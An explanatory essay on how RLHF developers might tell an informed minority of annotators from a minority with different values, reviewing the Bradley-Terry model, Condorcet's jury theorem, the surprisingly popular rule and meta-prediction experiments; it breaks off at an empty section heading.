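# Telling correct minority judgments from minority values in human feedback

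## Why does it matter whether a dissenting annotator has different facts or different values?

Human feedback consists of ratings, rankings and comparisons of AI outputs that developers use to train or test an AI system. The people who supply it are called annotators, and most of them are paid contractors. Annotators often disagree. One in the minority may have noticed a mistake that the others missed, or may want something different from an AI system than the others do. Developers should treat these two cases in opposite ways, but in the usual data both appear as one label that does not match the rest.

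### From a comparison to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard description of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce more responses that the reward model scored highly.

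A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links comparisons to scores. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If seven of ten annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the developer reduces the ten votes to one majority label before fitting, the three dissenting votes are lost, and only the rest of the data limits how large the fitted gap becomes.

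Keeping all ten votes helps less than one might hope. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of fitting ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Pooling the annotators therefore amounts to applying a voting rule. Dissenting votes narrow the gap between two responses' scores, but training still steers towards the response with the higher score. In practice the gap may barely narrow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained one reward model on combined labels from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset with a five-point scale. On pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average. Where annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the average gap was still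 1.34.

Majority voting is useful when the target is the researchers' judgment and annotators sometimes make mistakes, because it cancels some of those mistakes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But the team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money. With only one label per comparison, the data can't show whether annotators would have disagreed.

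Companies still collect comparisons from people. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is not publicly known. He also describes five- and eight-point scales that let annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, but developers often discard this detail by reducing the answer to a binary choice.

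### Error, fact and value

A dissenting label can have three origins. A plain error is a slip, such as misreading the instructions, clicking the wrong button or not paying attention. A factual disagreement concerns a question whose answer does not depend on what the annotators want or value, such as whether a dose of a medicine is safe. A value disagreement would remain even if everyone knew all the relevant facts.

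The developer should discard errors or let a vote average them out. When annotators disagree about facts, the developer should look for the right answer, whoever gave it. A disagreement about values may have no right answer, and it makes sense to preserve the difference, or at least to settle it by a procedure the losing side could accept as fair.

Researchers who study annotation usually don't divide disagreements into those about facts and those about values. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate annotation error from legitimate variation in human judgment, and argue that developers should preserve the variation for its own sake. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort tasks from objective, such as counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, to subjective, such as identifying sexist language. They treat disagreement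 as noise to minimise on objective tasks and as something to keep on subjective ones. Both schemes are useful against careless labelling, but neither has an obvious place for a lone annotator who is right on an objective task when the majority is wrong.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) classifies the sources of disagreement more finely, into those in the data, the task and the annotators. It also distinguishes systematic from random variation, since a model can learn only the systematic kind. Excluding random variation removes accidental errors, but it does not separate knowledge from taste, because a trained nurse and a person who dislikes long answers will both differ from the crowd systematically.

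Zhang and colleagues give the best available indication of how much disagreement in real preference data is factual. They found annotators preferring opposite responses in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in a second dataset, MultiPref. Three of them then sorted samples of these cases by cause, allowing several causes per case. Response length played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 38% of the MultiPref cases. Errors and hallucinations in the responses played a part in 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 14% of the MultiPref cases. Xu and colleagues cite this work for the claim that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements, but this category covers errors made by the AI. It would include both cases where an annotator caught a false statement that the others missed and cases where an annotator saw the same false statement as everyone else but cared about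 it less.

### Two opposite mistakes

Suppose three annotators rate a chatbot's advice on combining two medicines. Two find the answer clear and helpful. The third, a pharmacist who knows the combination is dangerous, rejects the answer. Training on the majority vote then teaches the model to give dangerous advice. The pharmacist is an informed minority, meaning a minority that is correct because it has evidence most others lack.

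Knowledge of this kind does change ratings. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, describe earlier work on gang-related tweets, in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgments than other annotators. But a difference between experts and other annotators does not by itself show that the experts know better. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated every pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous and found that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Some of those reversals may come from errors that only the experts caught, and others from a different idea of what a good answer looks like. The two experts also disagreed with each other on about half of the pairs in the full dataset, so asking an expert is at best a partial solution.

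The opposite mistake is to treat different values as ignorance and try to correct them. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help school students with college admissions. It asks its mostly well-off users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most do not, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which seriously harms the students who need it. The two groups disagree because their needs differ, not because either has a fact wrong, so giving them more information would not make their preferences agree. A developer who dropped the minority's ratings as unreliable, or coached those users until they answered like the rest, would destroy accurate information about what they need.

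Hate speech labels provide a real but less clear case. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that three annotators each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. On 42.6% of the split posts in the test set, the annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Annotators also highlighted the words behind their choice. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two annotators' highlighted words overlapped by more than half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hatred at different points. The overlap is evidence against careless reading, but it is weaker evidence about values, because two people can highlight the same word and hold different beliefs about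 who uses it and what they mean by it. Information about a text can also change a rating that looks like a pure expression of values. Fleisig and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a text offensive when told that it was in African-American English or that its author was probably Black.

Some annotators dissent because they have interpreted the question differently, not because they know more or hold different values. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that a single winning answer hides other valid ones. In the study, 20 Malaysians accepted or rejected each of three responses to a prompt, with three people judging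 each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the responses won majority acceptance, so picking one winner discards responses most people would have accepted. The count alone can't show that the discarded responses represent distinct viewpoints, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and random acceptances at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. But the paper's more general point holds, that a single score can't show whether a losing response is wrong or valid.

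### One rating can mix both

Sorting annotators into those who are better informed and those who have different values isn't enough, because a single rating can depend on both a belief and a value. For example, suppose three annotators judge whether the advice about medicines is acceptable. Each accepts it if they think the chance of harm is below the level they are willing to tolerate.

| Annotator | Believed chance of harm | Tolerated chance of harm | Rating |
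|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | Reject |
| B | 2% | 5% | Accept |
| C | 10% | 20% | Accept |

The vote is two to one for accepting, with A dissenting. A and B have the same tolerance for risk but differ on how likely harm is, which is a factual disagreement. A and C agree on the likelihood but differ in their tolerance for risk, which is a value disagreement. B and C gave the same rating even though they differ on both.

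If the true chance of harm is 10% and everyone learns this, B switches to rejecting, C still accepts, and the vote becomes two to one against. Rejection is then the informed majority decision, the option most people would choose if they knew the relevant facts, and A was an informed minority. If the true chance is 2%, A switches instead, and all three accept. The original votes are the same in both situations, so the developer cannot tell which one they are in, however they count the votes.

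The example also shows that each remedy fails when applied to the wrong annotator. If a developer decides that A is right and relabels the other two ratings as rejections, this corrects B's false belief but overrides C's values. Treating the split as a clash of perspectives and preserving both sides respects C, but it also preserves B's mistake about a medicine.

Annotators can also differ in both belief and tolerance. A fourth annotator, unlike A, might believe that the chance of harm is 4% and tolerate up to 8%. This person would accept the advice, but would reject it too on learning that the chance is really 10%. If they tolerated up to 15% instead, they would still accept it. In both cases, the rating recorded before they learned the true chance would be "accept".

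### What the annotator is there to do

Whether a developer should look for a correct minority depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Under *extension*, annotators try to answer as the system's designers would in cases the designers have no time to judge. Under *evidence*, annotators supply independent information that the designers would be irrational to ignore. Under *authority*, annotators have standing to decide how the system behaves because they represent the wider population, so who they are matters more than whether their judgments match an independent truth.

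Coyne further divides the evidence role by whether annotators give evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people there would find a joke offensive. This distinction affects nearly every practical choice. For facts, a developer wants people with relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is a reasonable but fallible sign of quality. For a community's preferences, the developer wants a representative sample or unusually good judges of local opinion, and low agreement may accurately reflect disagreement in the community.

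Coyne reads InstructGPT as fitting the extension role. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Yet they also suggested giving extra weight to annotators from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. That suggestion makes little sense if the annotators' only job is to reproduce the researchers' opinions.

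Looking for a correct minority makes sense when annotators are providing evidence about facts. Under extension, the correct answer is whatever the designers would have said, and they can check a disputed case themselves. Under authority, an outvoted minority has lost a decision but was not mistaken about anything. If it loses every time, that is a fairness problem, which better detection of truth will not solve. When the goal is to measure a community's preferences, the minority's views are part of the result, so if 30% of people find a phrase offensive, that is the figure to report. A minority of annotators can still be right about that percentage when most have guessed it badly, but that does not make their own preference the correct one.

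Coyne notes that majority voting has a respectable defence even for questions of fact, based on a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each of three annotators is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, their majority is right 65% of the time, and adding more annotators raises that figure towards 100%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse. An informed minority appears in exactly the cases where most people share a false belief or lack the crucial evidence. In those cases, hiring more annotators makes the wrong answer look more secure.

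Coyne allows that the evidence and authority roles can coexist, and Fleisig and colleagues rely on both. When a statement may harm a demographic group, they want its members' ratings to receive special attention, both because the members have the most relevant experience and because they would suffer the harm. Both reasons are good, but the first gives outsiders grounds to change their minds about the harm, while the second gives the group a claim to be heard even if nobody else is persuaded.

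### Asking people about other people

Several methods try to find an informed minority by asking people for their own judgment and for a meta-prediction, which is an estimate of how others will judge the same question. For example, annotator A might reject the medical advice and estimate that only 20% of annotators will do the same.

The theory behind these methods assumes that all respondents share a set of beliefs, called the common prior, before any of them receives private information. In the medicine example, the common prior could be the general view that chatbot advice of this kind is seldom dangerous. A signal is the private information that sets one person's answer apart, such as a warning about the combination that A has read and B has not. A knows that few people have seen the warning, so A can hold an unpopular opinion and accurately predict that it will be unpopular. B doesn't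 know the warning exists and may expect nearly everyone to accept. The surprisingly popular rule, the simplest of the methods, uses this asymmetry by selecting the answer that more people gave than respondents predicted on average.

In this theory, a signal can be a personal taste as well as a piece of evidence, so C's high tolerance for risk counts as a signal in the same formal sense as the warning that A read. C, too, may know that few people share this tolerance. (Kraus and Kroll use "signal" differently, for any disagreement worth keeping.)

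## How can a minority be shown to be right without an answer key?

When nobody can look up the right answer, people usually settle a factual question by counting votes. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites, is the main argument for trusting the count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem assumes every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. The votes then behave like tosses of a biased coin. As the number of votes grows, the share that are correct settles at p, so the correct side has the majority.

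### When the commonest evidence misleads

Voters who share evidence also share mistakes. If a witness who seems honest lies, most of a jury may reach the wrong verdict. Theorists deal with this by requiring votes to be independent only within each possible state of the world, such as guilt or innocence. But then they must also require competence within each state, meaning that a juror is right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. A juror can be right most of the time overall and still not meet this requirement.

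Suppose there are two equally likely possible worlds, A and B. A piece of evidence, signal a, reaches 90% of people in world A and 60% in world B. Everyone else receives signal b. People with signal a vote for A, and people with signal b vote for B. A randomly chosen person is then right 90% of the time in world A and 40% of the time in world B, or 65% on average. The majority of a large crowd does worse than that because it votes for A in both worlds and so is right only half the time.

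*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) contrasts this kind of case with an earlier model by Austen-Smith and Banks. In the earlier model, more than half of people receive signal a in world A and more than half receive signal b in world B, so the most common signal always identifies the true world. McCoy and Prelec require only that signal a be more common in world A than in world B. The example's 90% and 60% satisfy this condition, even though a is the most common signal in both worlds.

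Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked 33 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg, as the people who said no probably knew. The yes voters probably remembered only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city, which nearly everyone would know whether or not it was the capital. When the same people were asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the majority correctly said yes.

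### Why confidence ratings do not solve the problem

Giving more weight to confident voters does not always identify the right answer. It would help if people who know that Harrisburg is the capital were surer of themselves, but in the MIT study yes and no voters were about equally confident about Philadelphia. Prelec and colleagues also proved that this method can fail even when everyone reasons perfectly. They made up figures for two questions that have opposite answers but produce exactly the same votes and the same confidence.

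| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before any private evidence | 58% | 33% |
| Share voting yes if "yes" is true | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if "no" is true | 67% | 17% |
| True answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |

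An analyst who sees only the votes and the confidence ratings can't tell the two questions apart, because the analyst doesn't know the prior (top row). The average probability for "yes" is 50% on both questions. For Philadelphia, that is lower than the prior of 58%, so people's private evidence on balance counted against "yes". For Columbia, it is higher than the prior of 33%, so the evidence counted in favour. An analyst who knew the prior could therefore find the right answer from the confidence ratings alone. But the analyst can't work out the prior from those ratings. Libgober (2021) observes in *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* that any prior between the lowest and highest beliefs in a group could have produced those beliefs, which here means anything between 17% and 67%.

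The general version of the proof covers any number of answers. For any answer that no respondent has ruled out completely, one can construct a prior and a set of signal frequencies under which that answer is true and perfect reasoners would produce exactly the votes and confidence ratings that the analyst observed. A larger sample doesn't help, because the proof already assumes an infinite one.

### The surprisingly popular rule

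Ideally, the analyst would know how people would vote in each possible world and could check which world the real vote matches. But asking for this directly is awkward. Most people can estimate how many others think Philadelphia is the capital, but Libgober suggests they may struggle to say how many would think so *if it were* the capital. The surprisingly popular rule therefore uses only the easier question.

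*Extracting more wisdom from the crowd* (McCoy, 2018) sets out the procedure for a question with two answers. Each respondent votes for an answer and predicts what share of the sample will vote for each. The analyst calculates the actual vote shares and the plain average of the predictions, then selects the answer whose actual share is higher than its average predicted share.

In the example with worlds A and B, suppose that B is the actual world. People with signal a use Bayes' rule to work out how likely world A is:

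P(A given a) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

People with signal a put the probability of world A at 60%, so they vote for A. They know that 90% of people would vote for A in world A and 60% in world B, so they predict that A will get 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the votes. People with signal b put the probability of world A at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, so they vote for B and predict that A will get 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% of the votes.

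Since B is the actual world, 60% of people have signal a and 40% have signal b. The average prediction for A is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%, but A gets only 60% of the votes. B gets 40% against an average prediction of 26.8%, so the rule correctly selects B. If A were the actual world, A would get 90% against an average prediction of 76.8%, and the rule would select A, whereas the majority votes for A in both worlds.

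Both groups predict a majority for A, but people who vote for A predict a larger one. Psychologists have often found such a gap in real predictions, and they call it the false consensus effect. In one experiment that McCoy and Prelec describe, researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would also agree, while those who refused predicted 30%. This effect need not be a mistake, because someone who knows only their own answer can reasonably use it as a sample of one.

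The proof has two steps. People who vote for an answer find it more probable than other people do, and more probable than the prior alone would suggest. By Bayes' rule, votes for the answer must then be more common in the world where it is true. In the example, B gets 40% of votes in world B and only 10% in world A.

The second step concerns the predictions. Each person's prediction is a weighted average of the vote shares in the two worlds, so it must lie between them. If someone gives probability c to the actual world, their prediction for the correct answer is too low by

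(1 − c) × (its share in the actual world − its share in the other world).

This shortfall is never negative, and it is zero only for someone who is certain of the truth. The average prediction of the vote for the correct answer is therefore too low, which makes the correct answer the surprisingly popular one. In the example, people with signal a underestimate the vote for B by 0.6 × 30 = 18 percentage points, and people with signal b underestimate it by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. The average shortfall is 13.2 points, the gap between the actual vote of 40% and the average prediction of 26.8%.

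The proof requires people who hold the wrong answer to have some idea of how the vote would look if they were wrong, which is a demanding assumption for someone who has never heard of Harrisburg. It does not require the minority to be especially confident or to include any experts.

### What the proof takes for granted

Besides a common prior, the proof assumes that respondents know how common each signal would be in each world. If they underestimate how far misleading evidence has spread, the rule can select the wrong answer. Suppose again that B is the actual world and signal a reaches 60% of people, but everyone believes that a reaches 55% of people in world A and 30% in world B. Nobody will then predict more than 55% of votes for A, so when A gets 60%, the rule selects it.

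McCoy and Prelec accept that the common prior is not entirely realistic. For example, a specialist may know how rare a disease is when other respondents don't. But the assumption is hard to give up. Libgober shows that if people with different signals can also start from different priors, any pattern of predictions is consistent with some account of what they know, so we can no longer infer anything about the evidence from the predictions.

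The signals must also be independent within each world. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, give an example where they are not, in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene and every juror sees the same incriminating evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. Asking jurors for predictions can't overcome this limit, because their replies contain no information about the crime beyond the evidence they all saw. Prelec and colleagues therefore promise only the best answer given the available evidence, and suggest adding "given current evidence" to the question.

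Evidence that only some people share can do more damage. Suppose a false rumour reaches 30% of respondents, and those who believe it think that hardly anyone else has heard it. They vote for the false answer and predict that 10% of people will agree, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 6.5%, far below the actual 30%, so the false answer is surprisingly popular by a wide margin. The believers look just like the people who know about Harrisburg, because both groups hold an unpopular view and expect it to be unpopular. The rule relies on respondents knowing roughly how far such a rumour would spread if it were false, and here they do not.

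Another condition is that each answer gets more votes in the world where it is true. For ideal respondents this follows from the first step of the proof, but only if some people vote each way. If the prior for A in the example were 85% instead of 50%, people with signal b would still think A was 59% likely. Everyone would vote for A and predict that everyone else would too, so neither answer would get more votes than predicted, even though 40% of people in world B have evidence for B. The theorem allows a different voting threshold, which can solve this problem. If the analyst asks people to vote for A only when they think it is at least 70% likely, those with signal b will vote for B and the rule will work again.

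The theorem describes an infinite crowd, and small samples add random error. With the original numbers, the average prediction for A rises slightly with the number of A voters in the sample, and the rule selects A only if A gets more than 75% of the vote. In world B, A's expected share is 60%, but in a sample of 30 people it will exceed 75% about 4% of the time. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents on randomly generated questions. Individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%, while the surprisingly popular rule was almost always right in large samples.

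Respondents must also answer honestly. Someone who wants an answer to win can predict an unrealistically low vote for it. This is one reason to pay people according to their scores under the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that rewards accurate predictions.

The theorem does not require perfect arithmetic, however. Suppose each person predicts the vote only in the world they think more likely. In the example, A voters would predict 90% for A and B voters 60%, for an average of 78%, and the rule would still select B. Answering "50%" when the question seems too hard is more harmful, because it pulls the result towards the majority. In the example, the rule would switch to A if more than about 57% of each group did this.

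Finally, the whole argument supposes that one of the answers is true, which may not hold for a question about values.

### More than two answers

With three or more answers, several can be more popular than predicted at the same time. The figures below are for an invented question with three equally likely answers, where C is true. As before, people vote for the answer their signal makes most likely.

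| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes if A is true | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Votes if B is true | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Votes if C is true (actual votes) | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Average prediction | 54.7% | 27.6% | 17.7% |
| Prediction-normalised vote | 0.71 | 1.13 | 1.80 |

A wins the ordinary vote. B and C both get more votes than predicted, so being more popular than predicted is not enough to identify the correct answer.

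Prelec and colleagues use the prediction-normalised vote instead. For an answer k, it is

V(k) = (share voting k) × Σᵢ [P(i | k) / P(k | i)].

P(i | k) is the share of votes that people who voted for k predict, on average, for i. The sum runs over all answers, including k. To estimate it, the analyst needs every respondent to predict each answer's share of the votes.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio P(i | k) / P(k | i) equals the share of votes expected for i before anyone knew which world was actual, divided by the share expected for k. Adding the ratios over all answers i gives 1 divided by k's expected share, so V(k) is k's actual share of the vote divided by its expected share. In the 90/60 example, the expected shares are 75% for A and 25% for B. The scores are 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for A and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for B, so B wins. The analyst does not need to know the expected shares beforehand, because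 the two groups' predictions imply them.

For ideal respondents, these scores are also proportional to the probability that each group of voters assigned to the right answer. B's score is twice A's because B voters thought world B was 80% likely and A voters thought it was 40% likely. The method selects the answer whose voters would be least surprised to learn the truth.

This method works only if the voters for each answer think it more probable than anyone else does. The paper gives a counterexample in which the first of three answers is true. Its own voters think it is 40% likely. Another group thinks it is 45% likely but votes for the second answer, which they think is 55% likely. The second group would be less surprised by the truth, so the method selects the second answer, which is wrong. The formula also divides by people's predictions of the vote, so when they expect an answer to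 get only one or two percent, a small error in their predictions can change its score a great deal.

Sometimes the right answer gets no votes. Prelec and colleagues describe three coins that are equally likely to be in use: one lands heads two times in three, one lands tails two times in three, and one is fair. Each person sees a single toss. Those who see heads think the heads-biased coin is most likely, and those who see tails favour the tails-biased coin, so nobody votes for the fair one. If the coin is fair, no rule that picks among the answers people voted for can be right. But the analyst can still identify the coin by asking people what they saw, how likely they think each coin is, and what they expect others to have seen. From the likelihoods and predictions, the analyst can work out how often each coin lands heads. The reported tosses are evenly split, which matches only the fair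 coin. This method requires respondents to report their evidence separately from their conclusion.

### From a rule to a statistical model

The surprisingly popular rule selects an answer but does not give the probability that it is correct. It treats an answer whose vote share exceeds the predicted share by one point the same as one that exceeds it by thirty. McCoy and Prelec built the possible worlds model to calculate that probability, and published a later version as *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* (2024).

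The model describes how respondents produce their replies, and a computer then works backward from those replies. In the two-answer version, a prior sets how likely each possible world is, and one of these worlds is actual. Each respondent receives a signal whose probability depends on the actual world. The respondent works out how likely each answer is and, barring some error, votes for the more probable one. The respondent also predicts the vote, and the model treats this prediction as the ideal Bayesian prediction plus random noise.

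The analyst sees only the votes and predictions. The computer tries many combinations of prior, signal frequencies, noise levels and actual world, and spends more time on those that make the observed replies likely. The share of time it spends on combinations in which A is true gives the probability of A. The model requires only that each signal be more common in the world it points to, so it can apply even when most people receive the wrong signal.

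McCoy and Prelec tested how much the predictions matter by removing them. The model then amounted to majority voting, since the probabilities it assigned followed the vote shares almost perfectly, with a median rank correlation of 0.995 across seven datasets. They also found some evidence that the model's estimated priors reflected what people commonly know. For questions about US state capitals, the estimated prior for a city correlated moderately, at about 0.5, with the number of web pages that mentioned both the city and the state.

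When the same people answer many questions, the model can also estimate each person's expertise, defined as access to the right evidence. If an ordinary respondent has probability p of receiving the correct signal, someone with expertise e has probability p + e(1 − p), where e runs from 0 to 1. On a hard question where p is 40%, someone with expertise of 0.5 has a 70% chance of receiving the correct signal. The model can therefore rate a person as an expert even if they are in the minority on many questions, provided the predictions suggest that the minority was right.

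Older models of group knowledge estimate competence from agreement with the other respondents, so they would tend to give that person a lower rating. In practice the difference was small. Across 220 respondents, the possible worlds model's estimates of expertise correlated at 0.79 with people's real accuracy, compared with 0.74 for a model based on consensus. Agreeing with the crowd was evidently a good sign of knowledge on most of these questions. The choice of model would matter more on questions the crowd usually got wrong.

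McCoy and Prelec had to rule out negative expertise in advance, a choice that favours dissenters. In their model, nobody can be less likely than an ordinary respondent to receive the correct signal. If a small group disagreed with the majority on every question and was right every time, a model that allowed negative expertise might infer that the group's members always received the wrong signal, and choose the majority's answer each time. Ruling this out gives the group a chance of being recognised as experts, depending on what everyone predicted. But the model then cannot represent a group that is consistently misinformed. It also has no separate category for people who keep dissenting because their tastes are different.

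## How often does the surprisingly popular rule find the right answer?

The proof behind the surprisingly popular rule assumes ideal respondents, so experiments are needed to show how well the rule works with real people. Researchers have tested it on questions whose answers they could check, either immediately or after the event. It has done very well on state capitals and fairly well on school science, but only about as well as choosing the most popular answer on sports and elections.

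### The original tests

Prelec and colleagues ran seven studies in four domains, with 490 two-answer questions in all.

| Domain | Respondents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | Three groups: 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students, 33 people from MIT | The same 50 for each group |
| General knowledge | 39 online workers | 80 |
| Skin lesions | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
| Art prices | Two groups: 20 art professionals, 20 MIT graduate students | The same 90 for each group |

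Each capitals question, like the Philadelphia example, named the largest city in a state and asked whether it was the capital. The largest city is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states, so the rule should do well here. Across the three groups, the rule made 48% fewer errors than majority voting.

On general knowledge, the rule made only 14% fewer errors, even though the researchers had used pilot surveys to choose questions on which the majority would be wrong about as often as it was right. In the pilot, for example, only 30% of people knew that Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. But the respondents' predictions of the vote contained little information. The predicted vote was between 40% and 60% on 81% of these questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. When predictions are near 50%, the rule tends to pick the majority's answer, so it had few chances to overturn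 a wrong one.

The dermatologists, who had 10.5 years of experience on average, judged from photographs whether lesions were benign or malignant, which biopsies had already established. They predicted their colleagues' opinions on an eleven-point scale, from complete agreement on "benign" to complete agreement on "malignant", rather than as percentages. Prelec and colleagues compared methods using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the truth and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The rule had the highest kappa in this study and in the other six.

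The art studies show most clearly how the rule changes a verdict. Respondents put each work into one of four price ranges and predicted how many others would price it above $30,000. Someone who doesn't recognise a work can reasonably guess that it is cheap, since expensive works are rare. But when everyone makes this guess, a vote counts it once per person. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000, while the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Under the rule, a work needed only about 25% of the votes to count as expensive.

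This removed the bias against high prices, so a work worth exactly $30,000 now had an even chance of being classed as expensive. But that means the rule must have wrongly classed as expensive many works worth slightly less, which the majority would have classed correctly.

### What the headline figures measure

Across all 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, or about 79 errors for every 100 the majority made. There were 300 different questions, but the total is 490 because three groups answered the same capitals questions and two groups priced the same artworks.

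The other widely quoted figure, 24.2% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting, comes from a smaller set of questions on which respondents also rated their confidence. Prelec and colleagues report 290 questions in this set, although the three studies they list as measuring confidence contain only 210. On this set the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than the majority. Together, the two percentages imply that confidence-weighted voting made about 15% fewer errors than the majority.

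A 2017 news article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported both figures as if they covered all four domains, which would suggest that confidence-weighted voting did worse than simple majority voting, when it did better. The surprisingly popular rule also made 22.2% fewer errors than a method that picks the answer whose supporters are most confident on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

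### Later tests on factual questions

Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, compared several methods on two larger sets of answers. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) collected the first for *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* by repeating the capitals questions with 89 people. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) collected the second for *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, turning American school worksheets into 500 science statements at five levels of difficulty, half of them true. Not counting people who admitted looking up answers, 459 online workers each judged 100 statements.

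The table gives the number of wrong answers under each method. "Most confident side" means the answer whose supporters were surer on average.

| Questions | Number | Majority | Most confident side | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals: largest city is the capital | 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Capitals: largest city is not the capital | 33 | 24 | 11 | 6 |
| Science, level 1 (easiest) | 100 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
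| Science, level 2 | 100 | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Science, level 3 | 100 | 29 | 20 | 15 |
| Science, level 4 | 100 | 35 | 27 | 25 |
| Science, level 5 (hardest) | 100 | 32 | 29 | 27 |

The rule cut errors from 24 to 7 on questions about capitals, an even larger improvement than in the original studies. On science questions, it cut them from 114 to 81, or by 29%. Most of the gain on science didn't require predictions, since choosing the more confident side cut errors to 90. Predictions helped more on capitals, where many people who mistook a big city for the capital were sure of their answer.

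The rule helped most on science questions of medium difficulty. It had little to correct on the easiest questions because the majority was almost always right. It may have helped less on the hardest ones because the people who were right knew less about what everyone else believed.

In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026) extended the rule from choosing between answers to ranking four items. They had 720 online workers judge countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and few people could predict a percentage for each. In the most detailed version, respondents therefore gave their own ranking and the one they thought would be most common. The method then takes the items two at a time and checks, for instance, whether more people put Russia above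 Vietnam than the predictions implied.

Individual rankings were about as inaccurate as random ones. Even so, in all three domains the method recovered the true order better than six standard voting rules, which had three times as many votes. When the task was only to find the top item, it beat all six on countries and films but not on paintings.

Hosseini and colleagues had to convert predicted rankings into percentages, using two numbers that they tuned on 15 of their 60 questions. Tuning requires some questions with known answers, which removes part of the original rule's appeal. Their reported averages cover all 60 questions, apparently including the 15 used for tuning, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

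### Football, elections and basketball

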